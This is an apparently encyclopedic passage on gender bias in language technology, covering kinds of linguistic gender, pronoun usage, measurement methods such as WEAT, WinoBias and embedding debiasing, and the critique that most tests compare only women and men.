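# Gender bias in language technology: the fairness view and its critics

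## How gender appears in language and in language systems

Gender bias in language technology usually means an unjustified difference in how computer systems treat or represent people of different genders. These systems analyse, translate or produce human language, and the field that builds them is called natural language processing (NLP). Since about 2016, NLP researchers have worked on measuring and reducing these differences, which most have defined as gaps between women and men. Critics object to that definition on several grounds, some of them incompatible with one another. Much of the disagreement is over the word "gender", which covers at least four different things in a sentence, only some of which a computer can identify from the text.

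The text "Alex is a nurse. The surgeon phoned Alex before they left the hospital." does not specify anyone's gender. The question of gender still comes up when four common kinds of system process it.

A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program computes the list from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. If writers tend to put "nurse" near "her", the numbers for "nurse" become more similar to those for "woman". Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, measured this effect with cosine similarity, a score that reaches its maximum of 1 when two lists, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. "Nurse" scored 0.746 with "woman" and 0.616 with "man". "Engineer" scored 0.409 with "woman" and 0.551 with "man", and "doctor" scored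 nearly the same with both.

Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Here the system has to decide whether "they" means Alex, the surgeon or both. If the text read "before she left", a system that links nurses with women would tend to choose Alex, even though nothing in the grammar supports that choice.

A machine translation system translating "nurse" into Italian must choose between *infermiera* for a woman and *infermiere* for a man, though the English word doesn't indicate gender. Human translators face the same choice. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2021) mentions a chef whose gender is never given in Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*. Translators working into languages with grammatical gender have made different choices about the chef's gender.

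Chatbots are built on language models, which learn to predict text. A chatbot asked to write a letter recommending Alex will soon need a pronoun. Dev and colleagues tested how an early language model, BERT, filled in the missing pronoun in sentences like "... is a nurse". For stereotypically male occupations, BERT gave "he" an average probability of 0.58 and "she" 0.16. For stereotypically female occupations, it gave "he" 0.18 and "she" 0.42. BERT is far weaker than current chatbots, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but are little evidence of the size of the effect today.

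### Four kinds of gender

Cao and Daumé III separate grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender, a division they take over, with changes, from linguistics.

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes with which other words must agree. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023), which describes software for characterising gender in texts in 55 languages, gives the example of the Italian *il libro* ("the book"), which is masculine although nothing about a book is male. According to *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in machine translation, Italian and German mark gender on nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives, while English marks it only on pronouns. Linguists generally hold that English has no grammatical gender, though a minority would count pronoun agreement. In languages with two or three genders, the class of a noun for a person corresponds fairly well to that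 person's gender. Other languages have many more noun classes and no such correspondence. *ConGA* concludes that only words for living beings can reveal social bias in a translation system, since the gender of a noun like "book" is purely grammatical.

Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", "uncle" or "Mrs." A word has it even when it refers to no particular person. In "Every son loves his parents", for example, "son" still takes "his". English sometimes marks lexical gender with an ending, such as the *-ess* in "waitress", but as *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) notes, it usually does not. A program cannot tell from the spelling of "uncle" that the word means a man, so it has to look the word up.

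Words have referential gender only when they refer to a particular person and express that person's gender. "She" is the obvious example in English. The noun "policeman" has referential gender when the speaker means a particular man, but only lexical gender in "every policeman needs to hold others accountable".

Social gender consists of the roles, traits and expectations that a society attaches to gender. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" picture a woman, though neither "cousin" nor "librarian" specifies a gender. Definitions vary. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* extends the term to a person's inner experience of gender, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) uses a category of "(bio-)social gender" that includes bodily traits, outward expression and identity as well as norms. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes the stereotype of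 a librarian from the cousin's own gender, which may not match it.

None of the four kinds of gender maps one to one onto another. The standard example is the German *Mädchen*, "girl". Its grammatical gender is neuter because of the diminutive ending *-chen*. Its lexical gender is female, and the person it refers to is generally female too. But in the idiom *Mädchen für alles* ("girl for everything", roughly a handyman), the person may be a man. Referential gender can shift even for one individual. Cao and Daumé III give the example of men who perform in drag and go by "she" on stage and "he" off it.

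Readers move from one kind of gender to another without noticing. In "John and Mary visited her mother", most people attach "her" to Mary because they guess a gender from each name and match it to the pronoun. With "Liang and Aditya visited her mother", a reader who does not know the names cannot do this. In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Cao and Daumé III tested which cues matter most. They took Wikipedia passages containing a pronoun and two candidate names, hid different gender cues, and asked paid online workers whom the pronoun referred to. Accuracy dropped significantly when neutral forms such as "they", "xey" and "ze" replaced "he" and "she". Names also helped. Gendered nouns and titles made no significant difference, but only 49% of the passages had such a noun and 3% a title, so the test was weak, especially for titles. Part of the drop with neutral pronouns may have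 occurred because "xey" was strange to people who had never seen it. Cao and Daumé III concede that no one can rewrite text in this way without flaws.

All this limits what a study of text can claim about gender. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* counts words whose meaning includes a gender and uses them as a stand-in for social gender, because much of social gender is not readily accessible in text. Other studies use pronouns or first names. Such stand-ins are called gender proxies, and findings depend on which one the researchers pick. They cannot simply correct for the choice afterwards because, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, fully separating the effects of the different kinds of gender on bias is infeasible.

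### Sex and gender

The four kinds describe language and expectation, but philosophers have not agreed on what a person's gender itself consists of. Until the 1960s, "gender" often referred to masculine and feminine words, such as *le* and *la* in French. Mari Mikkola's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the newer meaning to psychologists, among them Robert Stoller. In 1968 he used "sex" for biological traits and "gender" for the femininity or masculinity that a person shows, in order to describe people who felt that they were in the wrong body. Feminists used the distinction to argue that society produces many of the differences between women and men and can therefore change them, and that biology does not justify, say, keeping women out of politics.

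The distinction between sex and gender usually assigns chromosomes, sex organs and hormones to sex, and social role, position, behaviour or identity to gender. The philosopher Judith Butler accepts that bodies exist but argues that our understanding of sexed bodies is itself a social product, so that sex was always gender. Some feminists make a less sweeping argument, that even sex classification involves value judgements, because some people's bodies do not fit the usual criteria. Maria Patiño, an athlete with female genitalia who had always considered herself female, was barred from women's events by sports officials because she had XY chromosomes, until she won recognition. The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling estimates that 1.7% of people fall outside the usual sex classifications, though the figure depends heavily on which conditions are included. Gender-critical feminists challenge the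 distinction from the other side, holding that sex directly determines gender and that the two therefore cannot diverge.

*Nonbinary and Transgender Identities and Earnings* (Carpenter, Feir and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canadian census data, defines non-binary people as those who do not exclusively identify as men or women, and transgender people as those whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. Cisgender people are those whose gender matches that sex. Dev and colleagues use "gender" to mean only gender identity, or how people experience their own gender, as distinct from their bodies and from how they dress or behave. Many other NLP papers never define the term, and critics complain of a "folk model" in which gender is binary, fixed and inferred from the body.

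### Singular they and neopronouns

In English, these questions come up most often with pronouns. "They" can refer to a group, to things, to nobody in particular ("Every student loves their grade"), to one person whose gender the speaker does not know, or to one known person whose pronoun it is ("Parker saw themself in the mirror"). Singular "they" for someone of unknown gender goes back to the late 1300s. Cao and Daumé III date the non-binary use to at least the 1950s. Newspapers were slow to accept it, and the *Washington Post* did not allow singular "they" in its style guide until late 2015. Singular "they" still takes a plural verb, which bothers some people. Merriam-Webster's *A Note on the Nonbinary 'They'* compares it to "you", which was once a plural and still takes "are" when it means one person. Neopronouns are newer third-person forms such as "xe" and "ze", some of which have been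 in use since at least the 1970s.

Dev and colleagues argue that a person's pronouns do not establish whether they are a man, a woman or non-binary. Not all non-binary people use "they", and some people who use it are not non-binary. Transgender and non-binary people also use "he" and "she". Some people have several sets of pronouns or change them with the setting. For instance, someone who has not told colleagues that they are non-binary may accept "she" at work.

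Surveys confirm that people vary in the pronouns they use. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect*, a 2025 brief from a US charity for LGBTQ young people, draws on answers from 12,174 transgender and non-binary people aged 13 to 24. Of these, 32% used only "he" or only "she", 15% used only "they", and 26% combined "they" with "he" or "she". Another 17% accepted any pronoun, and 10% named a different one, most often "it" or a form of "xe" or "ze". The charity recruited through social media advertisements, so the shares may not hold for the whole population. The shares also combine transgender men and women with non-binary people. The Conversation's *College students are increasingly identifying beyond she and he* reports that among college applicants who did not go by "she" or "he" alone, nearly 97% listed "they". That figure includes applicants who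 also listed other pronouns, so it does not contradict the Trevor Project's results. "They" is very common as one option but much less common as the only one. Only 19 of the applicants used neopronouns exclusively.

A pronoun is therefore good evidence of how to refer to someone but weaker evidence of their gender. Misgendering, which means referring to a person with words that do not match their gender identity, still matters. It happens to cisgender people too. Cao and Daumé III cite the "Dear Sir" emails that computer science professors receive regardless of gender. How much pronouns matter also varies by language. In Estonian, where pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", they can be less central to a person's sense of gender.

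### Two kinds of harm

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* that calling a system biased is a value judgement that some of its behaviour harms someone, and that researchers should state why it is harmful. Following earlier work, they distinguish allocational from representational harms. An allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

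Cao and Daumé III give a hypothetical example of the first kind, in which a program extracts work experience from résumés. If a candidate has transitioned and changed his pronouns, the program might fail to connect the older "she" with the newer "he" and omit some of his jobs, which could lose him an interview. An example of the second kind comes from a survey by Dev and colleagues, in which non-binary respondents described translations from a language with one pronoun for everyone. The English read "She is a nurse" but "He is a doctor". Blodgett and colleagues count such stereotyping as a harm in itself, whether or not it leads to unfair decisions.

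### The positions in dispute

On the fairness view, gender bias is a measurable, unjustified difference in how a system treats or represents genders, which engineers should find and reduce. Some critics share that aim but object that most measurements have included only women and men, leaving out non-binary people and many transgender people. Others reject sorting people and words by gender at all, even to detect bias. Gender-critical writers, among others, object to building language systems around gender identity. The four camps disagree about which genders a test should include and what evidence can establish them. They also disagree about whether a bias score shows that anyone has been harmed, and about when a link between "nurse" and "woman" reflects prejudice and when it reflects who works as a nurse. A system writing about someone named Alex must either leave gender out of the sentence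 or make it visible, and even people who want inclusive language disagree about which it should do.

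## The fairness view: gender bias as a measurable gap between women and men

The fairness view starts from the principle that nobody should be treated worse because of their gender. In a language system, such treatment can be hard to see. It may result from a small difference between two lists of 300 numbers, and the person it disadvantages usually has nothing to compare the result with. People who hold the view therefore put much of their effort into measurement.

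### The case for measuring

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of gender bias in web search. Someone searches for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 student pages that are nearly identical apart from the names. A search engine can use a word embedding to relate "graduate research assistant" to "PhD student", which improves the results. But the embedding also places computing terms nearer to male names. If two pages differ only in the names "John" and "Mary", John's therefore ranks higher, although no one decided that it should and Mary is unlikely ever to find out.

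Scale makes the problem worse, because developers can build one embedding into any number of products, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects only that recruiter's candidates. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) add in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, that companies often switch off a system's learning once the product is in use. A bias can then persist for years where nobody routinely looks for it. Narayanan told the University of Bath (2017) that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns "which we might be trying to move away from".

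Systems can also enlarge a disparity. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) give the example of the word "manager" in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. In US employment statistics, 38.5% of managers were women, but in a large collection of web news, only 5.18% of mentions of managers were female. The three coreference systems they tested, which all used counts from that collection, predicted no female managers. A coreference system has to choose one answer for each pronoun, so if one gender is more common in the data, the system may choose it every time.

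Bolukbasi and colleagues defend reducing bias in embeddings against the objection that embeddings merely reflect society and that people should fix society instead. They answer that less biased systems might help with that in a small way, and that machine learning should at least not make things worse. They grant that the link between "programmer" and "he" could be a useful statistic in some applications, but given the risk of amplification, they would still "err on the side of neutrality". Their concern extends to associations that sound like praise. A link between women and "attractive" can lead to discrimination if it weakens the link between women and "professional".

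Gender bias doesn't strictly have to be expressed as a number, but there are practical reasons to measure it. A developer can only show that a system has become fairer by comparing results on the same test before and after a change, and a customer or regulator can only set a requirement if there is something to check. Caliskan and colleagues worried about résumé screening in particular and recommended that developers spell out what behaviour is acceptable. Few developers did so. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers and found that most newly published models came with no study of bias, although research on the subject was growing fast, with 83 papers in 2019 and 107 in 2020.

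The best-known tests date from 2016 to 2019. Their scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the systems tested, but researchers still use the test designs.

### Finding and removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an embedding made from Google News articles, in which each word has 300 numbers. With the lists again treated as arrows, subtracting one from another gives the step between two words, and pairs of words with a similar relation tend to have similar steps:

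$$\overrightarrow{\text{man}} - \overrightarrow{\text{woman}} \approx \overrightarrow{\text{king}} - \overrightarrow{\text{queen}}$$

A program can use arithmetic on word vectors to solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic produced "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". To find out how common such results were, the researchers generated 150 pairs of words related roughly as "she" is to "he" and showed each pair to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs (19%), including "nurse" and "surgeon". For 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", at least five workers found the analogy appropriate.

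Word embeddings place "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", an association that simple word counts would not have revealed. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to assume, so a count of these phrases would suggest that nursing is a male job. An embedding draws on the wider range of words that appear around "nurse".

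Before changing anything, the researchers had to decide which words ought to be neutral. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words. They treated all other words as neutral, including ordinary job titles. They admit the choice is partly subjective. "Rabbi", for instance, usually refers to a man, but some congregations have women rabbis.

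The method itself has three steps. The first is to find a gender direction. A single pair of words would be a poor guide, since "man" also appears in phrases like "man the station". The researchers therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the one direction that accounts for most of the variation in their differences (the first principal component). Call this direction $g$, an arrow of length 1. The part of a word $\vec{w}$ that lies along it is

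$$\vec{w}_g = (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For arrows of length 1, this sum is the same as cosine similarity. A score for the whole embedding follows from averaging over the set $N$ of neutral words:

$$\text{DirectBias} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(\vec{w}, g)|$$

A score of 0 would mean that no neutral word leans either way. For 327 occupations the score was 0.08.

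The second step, neutralising, removes the gender part from every neutral word and stretches what is left back to length 1:

$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec{w} - \vec{w}_g}{\lVert \vec{w} - \vec{w}_g \rVert}$$

The third step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should keep their gender but differ in nothing else. Let $\mu$ be the average of the two words, $\mu_g$ the part of that average along $g$, and $\nu = \mu - \mu_g$ the rest. Each word in the pair becomes

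$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \nu + \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\;\frac{\vec{w}_g - \mu_g}{\lVert \vec{w}_g - \mu_g \rVert}$$

An invented embedding with two numbers per word, the first for gender, shows why neutralising alone isn't enough. In this embedding, "babysit" is (0.8, 0.6), "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8) and "grandfather" is (−0.28, 0.96). "Babysit" has a similarity of 0.96 with "grandmother" and 0.35 with "grandfather". Neutralising changes "babysit" to (0, 1), and the similarities become 0.80 and 0.96, so "babysit" is now closer to "grandfather". Equalising then changes "grandmother" to (0.47, 0.88) and "grandfather" to (−0.47, 0.88), which gives "babysit" a similarity of 0.88 with both.

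On the real embedding, the crowd workers judged 6% of analogies stereotyped, down from 19%. "He is to doctor as she is to" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse", while analogies based on definitions or anatomy, such as "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer", remained. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed. The researchers also tried a softer version that removed less of the bias but kept more of the original distances between words, which preserves distinctions such as the fact that people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one.

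They were less sure about indirect bias, meaning associations between two neutral words that arise from gender. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their calculation gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" ranked lower among the occupations closest to "softball", but the researchers could not measure the improvement because they had no independent standard for how similar the two words should be. Later researchers found that this kind of debiasing was largely superficial, so the drop to 6% is better evidence about analogies than about the embedding as a whole.

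### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues focused on measurement. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that measures how quickly people pair concepts. People respond faster when they see the concepts as similar. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

The test needs four lists of words. Two contain the targets, $X$ and $Y$, which might be male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. The other two contain the attributes, $A$ and $B$, such as words for men and words for women. For each target word $w$, the program computes how much closer it is to $A$ than to $B$:

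$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w}, \vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w}, \vec{b})$$

The effect size compares the average of these differences in the two target lists and divides the gap by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

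A $d$ of 0 means the two lists of targets do not differ on average. With lists of equal length, $d$ can't go above 2.

Dev and colleagues measured cosines for "nurse", "engineer", "doctor" and "stylist", which are enough to work through the calculation. Here $A$ contains only "man" and $B$ contains only "woman".

| Occupation | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
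| doctor | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.018 |
| engineer | 0.551 | 0.409 | 0.142 |
| nurse | 0.616 | 0.746 | −0.130 |
| stylist | 0.382 | 0.455 | −0.073 |

Let $X$ be "doctor" and "engineer", and $Y$ "nurse" and "stylist". The average difference is 0.080 for $X$ and about −0.102 for $Y$, a gap of about 0.182. Dividing this gap by the sample standard deviation of the four differences, 0.119, gives an effect size of about 1.5.

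That effect size looks enormous, since psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, but four words can only illustrate the method. Caliskan and colleagues check a result with a permutation test, which reshuffles the target words into new pairs of lists and counts how often chance produces a gap as big as the real one. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even the most extreme result would turn up by chance one time in six, far above the usual threshold of one in twenty. With so few words, the effect size also depends heavily on the formula for the standard deviation. The population version, which divides by four instead of the sample version's three, would give about 1.8.

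The full test used longer lists and an embedding made from 840 billion words of web text. With eight male names, eight female names, eight career words and eight family words, the effect size was 1.81, with men's names closer to career and women's to family. The corresponding experiment on people had given 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two sets of numbers don't have the same interpretation. The "subjects" in WEAT are words, so the larger number doesn't mean that the embedding was more than twice as sexist as the people. But the associations ran in the same direction. Female terms were also closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). As a check on the method, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced uncontroversial associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects (1.50).

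They also compared the embedding with US employment figures from 2015. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of its workers who were women. The embedding therefore reflected real differences in who does which work, which complicates any claim that the association is simply an error.

WEAT also has technical weaknesses. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* advises caution because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. The score is also relative. If all four differences in the table rose by 0.2, all four occupations would lean towards "man", but $d$ would stay the same. The original test also requires each word to have one fixed list of numbers, whereas in models such as BERT the numbers depend on the sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word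 Representations* (2019) addressed this by putting the WEAT words into short templates such as "T likes A". It also points out that a large effect size may not be statistically significant.

### Test sentences for coreference and translation

An embedding is only one component of a system, and a skewed component doesn't always produce a skewed result. In 2018 two groups independently built tests of how coreference systems behave, both modeled on the Winograd schema, a kind of pronoun puzzle that is easy for people and difficult for programs.

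*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Each sentence has one pronoun and two people, identified only by job. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives an example of the style: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The pronoun refers to the developer, but a reader needs some knowledge of the world to see that. In other sentences, a reader can resolve the pronoun from grammar alone, as in "The counselor thanked the guard and praised her", where "her" can't refer to the counselor.

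Zhao and colleagues used labour statistics to decide which answers counted as stereotyped. Women made up 20% of developers and 90% of nurses, so linking "she" to the developer goes against the stereotype, while linking "she" to the nurse fits it. A system passes if it does equally well on both kinds of sentence. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system makes wrong links or misses right ones. All three systems failed, scoring on average 21.1 points higher on the stereotyped sentences.

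The sentences were deliberately hard. When the researchers swapped the genders in ordinary documents, the most advanced system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Systems often did not rely on the stereotype when the text contained enough other clues. The 21.1-point gap therefore applies to text with few clues and does not estimate the error rate in everyday use.

Rudinger and colleagues wrote 720 Winogender sentences, in sets that differ only in the pronoun. The sentences cover 60 occupations, with two templates for each, two ways of describing the other person, and three pronouns ("she", "he" and "they"). In one template, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" must refer to the paramedic. The other ends "even though she was already dead", so "she" must refer to the passenger. Neither answer should depend on the pronoun. Ten crowd workers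 read each sentence, and the majority gave the intended answer for 718 of the 720.

The systems were much less consistent. Switching between "he" and "she" changed the answer in 68% of the pairs for an older system that ran on hand-written rules, 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural network. All three linked "he" to the occupation more often than "she", though the difference was modest for the neural network, at 87% against 80%. Their preferences also correlated with the labour market, at between 0.31 and 0.55. Rudinger and colleagues wrote that the sentences can show bias in a system but cannot prove its absence, and Zhao and colleagues give the same warning about WinoBias.

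Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, combined the two sets into 3,888 sentences and had six systems translate them from English into languages with grammatical gender. "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" implies that the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation should use *la doctora*. A biased system writes *el doctor*, which changes the meaning. For each sentence, a program matched the English noun to its translation and determined the gender from the word's form or its article. Native speakers who checked samples of the output agreed with the program on 87% of them and with one another on 90%.

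The table shows the 2019 results for Google Translate. Accuracy is the percentage of people whose gender the translation preserved. The next column shows how many F1 points higher the system scored on men than on women, and the last shows how many points higher it scored on stereotyped roles than on counter-stereotyped ones.

| Target language | Accuracy (%) | Advantage for men | Advantage for stereotyped roles |
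|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The last two columns measure different failings, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Microsoft's translator had no gap between men and women in German, so it would look fair from those totals alone, yet it scored 30.2 points higher on stereotyped roles than on counter-stereotyped ones. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes that a large negative value, where a system favours women or counter-stereotyped roles, is as undesirable as a large positive one. The test also has no reference translations, so it doesn't measure the quality of the rest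 of the sentence.

Stanovsky and colleagues ran a crude test of whether stereotypes were driving the errors. They added "pretty" before nouns for women and "handsome" before nouns for men. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian, as a second stereotype partly cancelled the first. This suggests that the systems were relying on stereotyped cues when they should have used the pronoun. It isn't a practical remedy, because a program would have to identify which people are women before it could add the right adjective. Some of the apparent errors also come from the languages themselves, since a word like Spanish *sastre*, "tailor", has no feminine form.

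### Training on gender-swapped text

If a system learns stereotypes from unbalanced text, one remedy is to balance the text. Zhao and colleagues examined OntoNotes, the collection of documents that developers used to train coreference systems. They found that over 80% of the people referred to as "he" or "she" were male, and that mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

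The researchers produced a second copy of the collection with the genders reversed. A program first replaced names with placeholders, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to his house". Crowd workers then rewrote gendered phrases for the other gender, and from their edits the researchers extracted substitution rules such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". Because "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" but to "his" in "her house", the program had to check the part of speech. The researchers then trained the systems on both copies. In the combined text, a job title appears equally often with either gender, and the other clues to what a pronoun refers to are unchanged.

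*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) calls this approach counterfactual data augmentation. It suits language models because they learn by predicting text, so nobody has to label the new sentences. It is also simple, and *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* reports that researchers have applied it widely. It is harder in languages with grammatical gender, where changing a noun's gender can mean changing the articles and adjectives that agree with it. Researchers have had to develop methods that re-inflect whole sentences in these languages. Work on the technique continues, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

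Zhao and colleagues combined gender-swapped text with debiased word embeddings. These are the F1 scores of their neural system on the WinoBias test set before and after:

| Sentences | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need world knowledge, before | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| Need world knowledge, after | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Grammar is enough, before | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
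| Grammar is enough, after | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

The remaining gaps were not statistically significant, and the score on ordinary documents fell only from 67.2 to 66.5, so the system met the researchers' standard.

The way it passed is less encouraging. In the sentences that require world knowledge, scores rose on counter-stereotyped cases by about as much as they fell on stereotyped ones, as one would expect when a system stops guessing from gender. In the sentences that grammar can settle, scores rose less than a point on counter-stereotyped cases and fell ten points on stereotyped ones, so nearly all of the reduction in that gap came from the system getting worse at sentences it used to handle well. This isn't necessarily a reason to reject the method, since the earlier score depended partly on a shortcut that worked only when the stereotype was true. But a gap should always be reported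 with the scores used to calculate it.

### Matched prompts for chatbots

People now mostly use language technology through chatbots, which don't produce coreference links to score, but the same kind of comparison still applies. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) describes several definitions of fairness, two of which correspond closely to the older tests. Group fairness compares the responses that different groups get to similar prompts. A chatbot would do badly on this measure if it mainly recommended cosmetics to women and electronics to men because that is what past customers bought. Counterfactual fairness requires the response to a request to stay consistent when the person's gender is switched, much like the comparison Rudinger and colleagues made with pronouns.

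*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) applies the idea to the user's name. The researchers draw up two lists of names, each typical of one group, such as women or men, with no name on both lists. They give the chatbot the same prompt twice, once with a random name from each list, and compare the responses. The groups can be narrower, for example Asian women and Asian men. The test uses only the first message of a conversation, because later messages may depend on what the chatbot has already said, which would make it difficult to hold everything but the name constant.

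Chatbots' career advice is harder to score than WinoBias. Each pronoun in WinoBias has a correct referent, so a gap between "he" and "she" is a difference in error rates. Two pieces of career advice can differ and both be reasonable. Chatbots also generate text partly at random, so even the same name will get different wording on a second try. Researchers need many prompts to separate patterns from that noise, and then a way to judge which patterns amount to stereotypes. A first name is also only a proxy for gender. Caliskan and colleagues found 50 popular American names, including Kelly, Taylor and Casey, that both women and men have.

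### Why start with two genders

Nearly all of these tests compare women with men. Defenders of the practice give the practical reason that the available data mostly cover these two groups. Rudinger and colleagues write that their gender categories "reflect limitations of the textual and real-world datasets we use". Both coreference tests define stereotypes using US labour statistics, which give the percentage of women in each occupation. Text data are also uneven. In English Wikipedia as of March 2021, Dev and colleagues counted over 15 million uses of "he" and 4.8 million of "she". "Xe" appeared about 4,500 times, mainly as the name of an organisation.

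Group size matters for statistical reasons too. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 20% of the examples from one group and 25% of those from another. By the usual conventions, a researcher needs about 1,100 examples from each group to detect that difference reliably. Researchers can easily find that many for women and men, but with a small group they could miss a real gap of that size or mistake a chance fluctuation for one. Starting with the two largest groups lets researchers establish that a method works at all, and Bolukbasi and colleagues expected theirs to extend to other kinds of bias.

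The argument is strongest for tests that rely on naturally occurring text or official statistics. It is weaker for sentences that researchers write themselves, where adding a pronoun takes very little work. Rudinger and colleagues included "they", and the neural system they tested linked it to the occupation only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for "she" and 87% for "he". They suggest the cause may be that "they" can be singular or plural. The gap between "they" and the other two pronouns was by far the largest they found in that system, and a comparison of women with men would have missed it.

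## The objection that bias research counts only two genders

Adding a third pronoun to a set of test sentences costs very little, yet few researchers have done it. Critics who share the aims of the fairness view regard this as its main defect in practice. They argue as follows:

1. Some people are neither men nor women.
2. The usual tests of gender bias compare women with men and leave out everyone else.
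3. A system can treat women and men equally well while treating other people worse.
4. A system can therefore pass all the usual tests and still fail people who are neither men nor women.

Suppose a program that writes reference letters always gets "he" and "she" right but changes "xe" to "he" every time. A test that compares women with men finds no gap, so the developer reports that the system is fair.

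Gender-critical writers would deny that anyone is neither a man nor a woman, but much of the objection does not depend on whether they are right. Some people go by "they" or "xe" whatever anyone else believes about their gender, and a program that changes their pronouns has made an error. Several researchers have read large numbers of papers and kept counts to try to establish whether the usual tests leave people out.

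### The folk model

The first count came from a neighbouring field, where Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers on software that guesses people's gender from photographs of their faces. Keyes was looking for a "folk understanding" of gender, which NLP researchers now usually call the folk model. It treats gender as binary (everyone is either a man or a woman), immutable (nobody can change category) and physiological (the body determines which category a person belongs to).

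Of the 58 papers, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as immutable and 60.3% as physiological. The last two figures are lower partly because many papers never discussed whether gender can change. One team, puzzled by a photograph tagged as female, wrote "we suspect it is a man in a wig". Keyes comments that the team did not consider that the person might be transgender.

The model's assumptions exclude different people. A binary test leaves out non-binary people, but it could in principle count a transgender woman as a woman. She is excluded only if the researchers also assume that gender never changes or that the body determines it. Keyes adds that the model poorly describes even how people classify strangers. Sociologists have found that people judge gender by posture, dress and voice as well as by the body, and then justify the judgement by pointing to physical features.

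### What the audits found

Cao and Daumé III adapted Keyes's approach to NLP. They examined a random sample of about 150 papers that mention "gender" from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP papers. Of the 84 papers on social gender, 92.8% assumed that it is binary. Of the 74 they could assess on whether gender can change, 94.5% assumed that it cannot. Only two of 56 papers on English considered singular "they" or neopronouns. Cao and Daumé III counted two of Daumé's earlier papers among those with strong binary assumptions.

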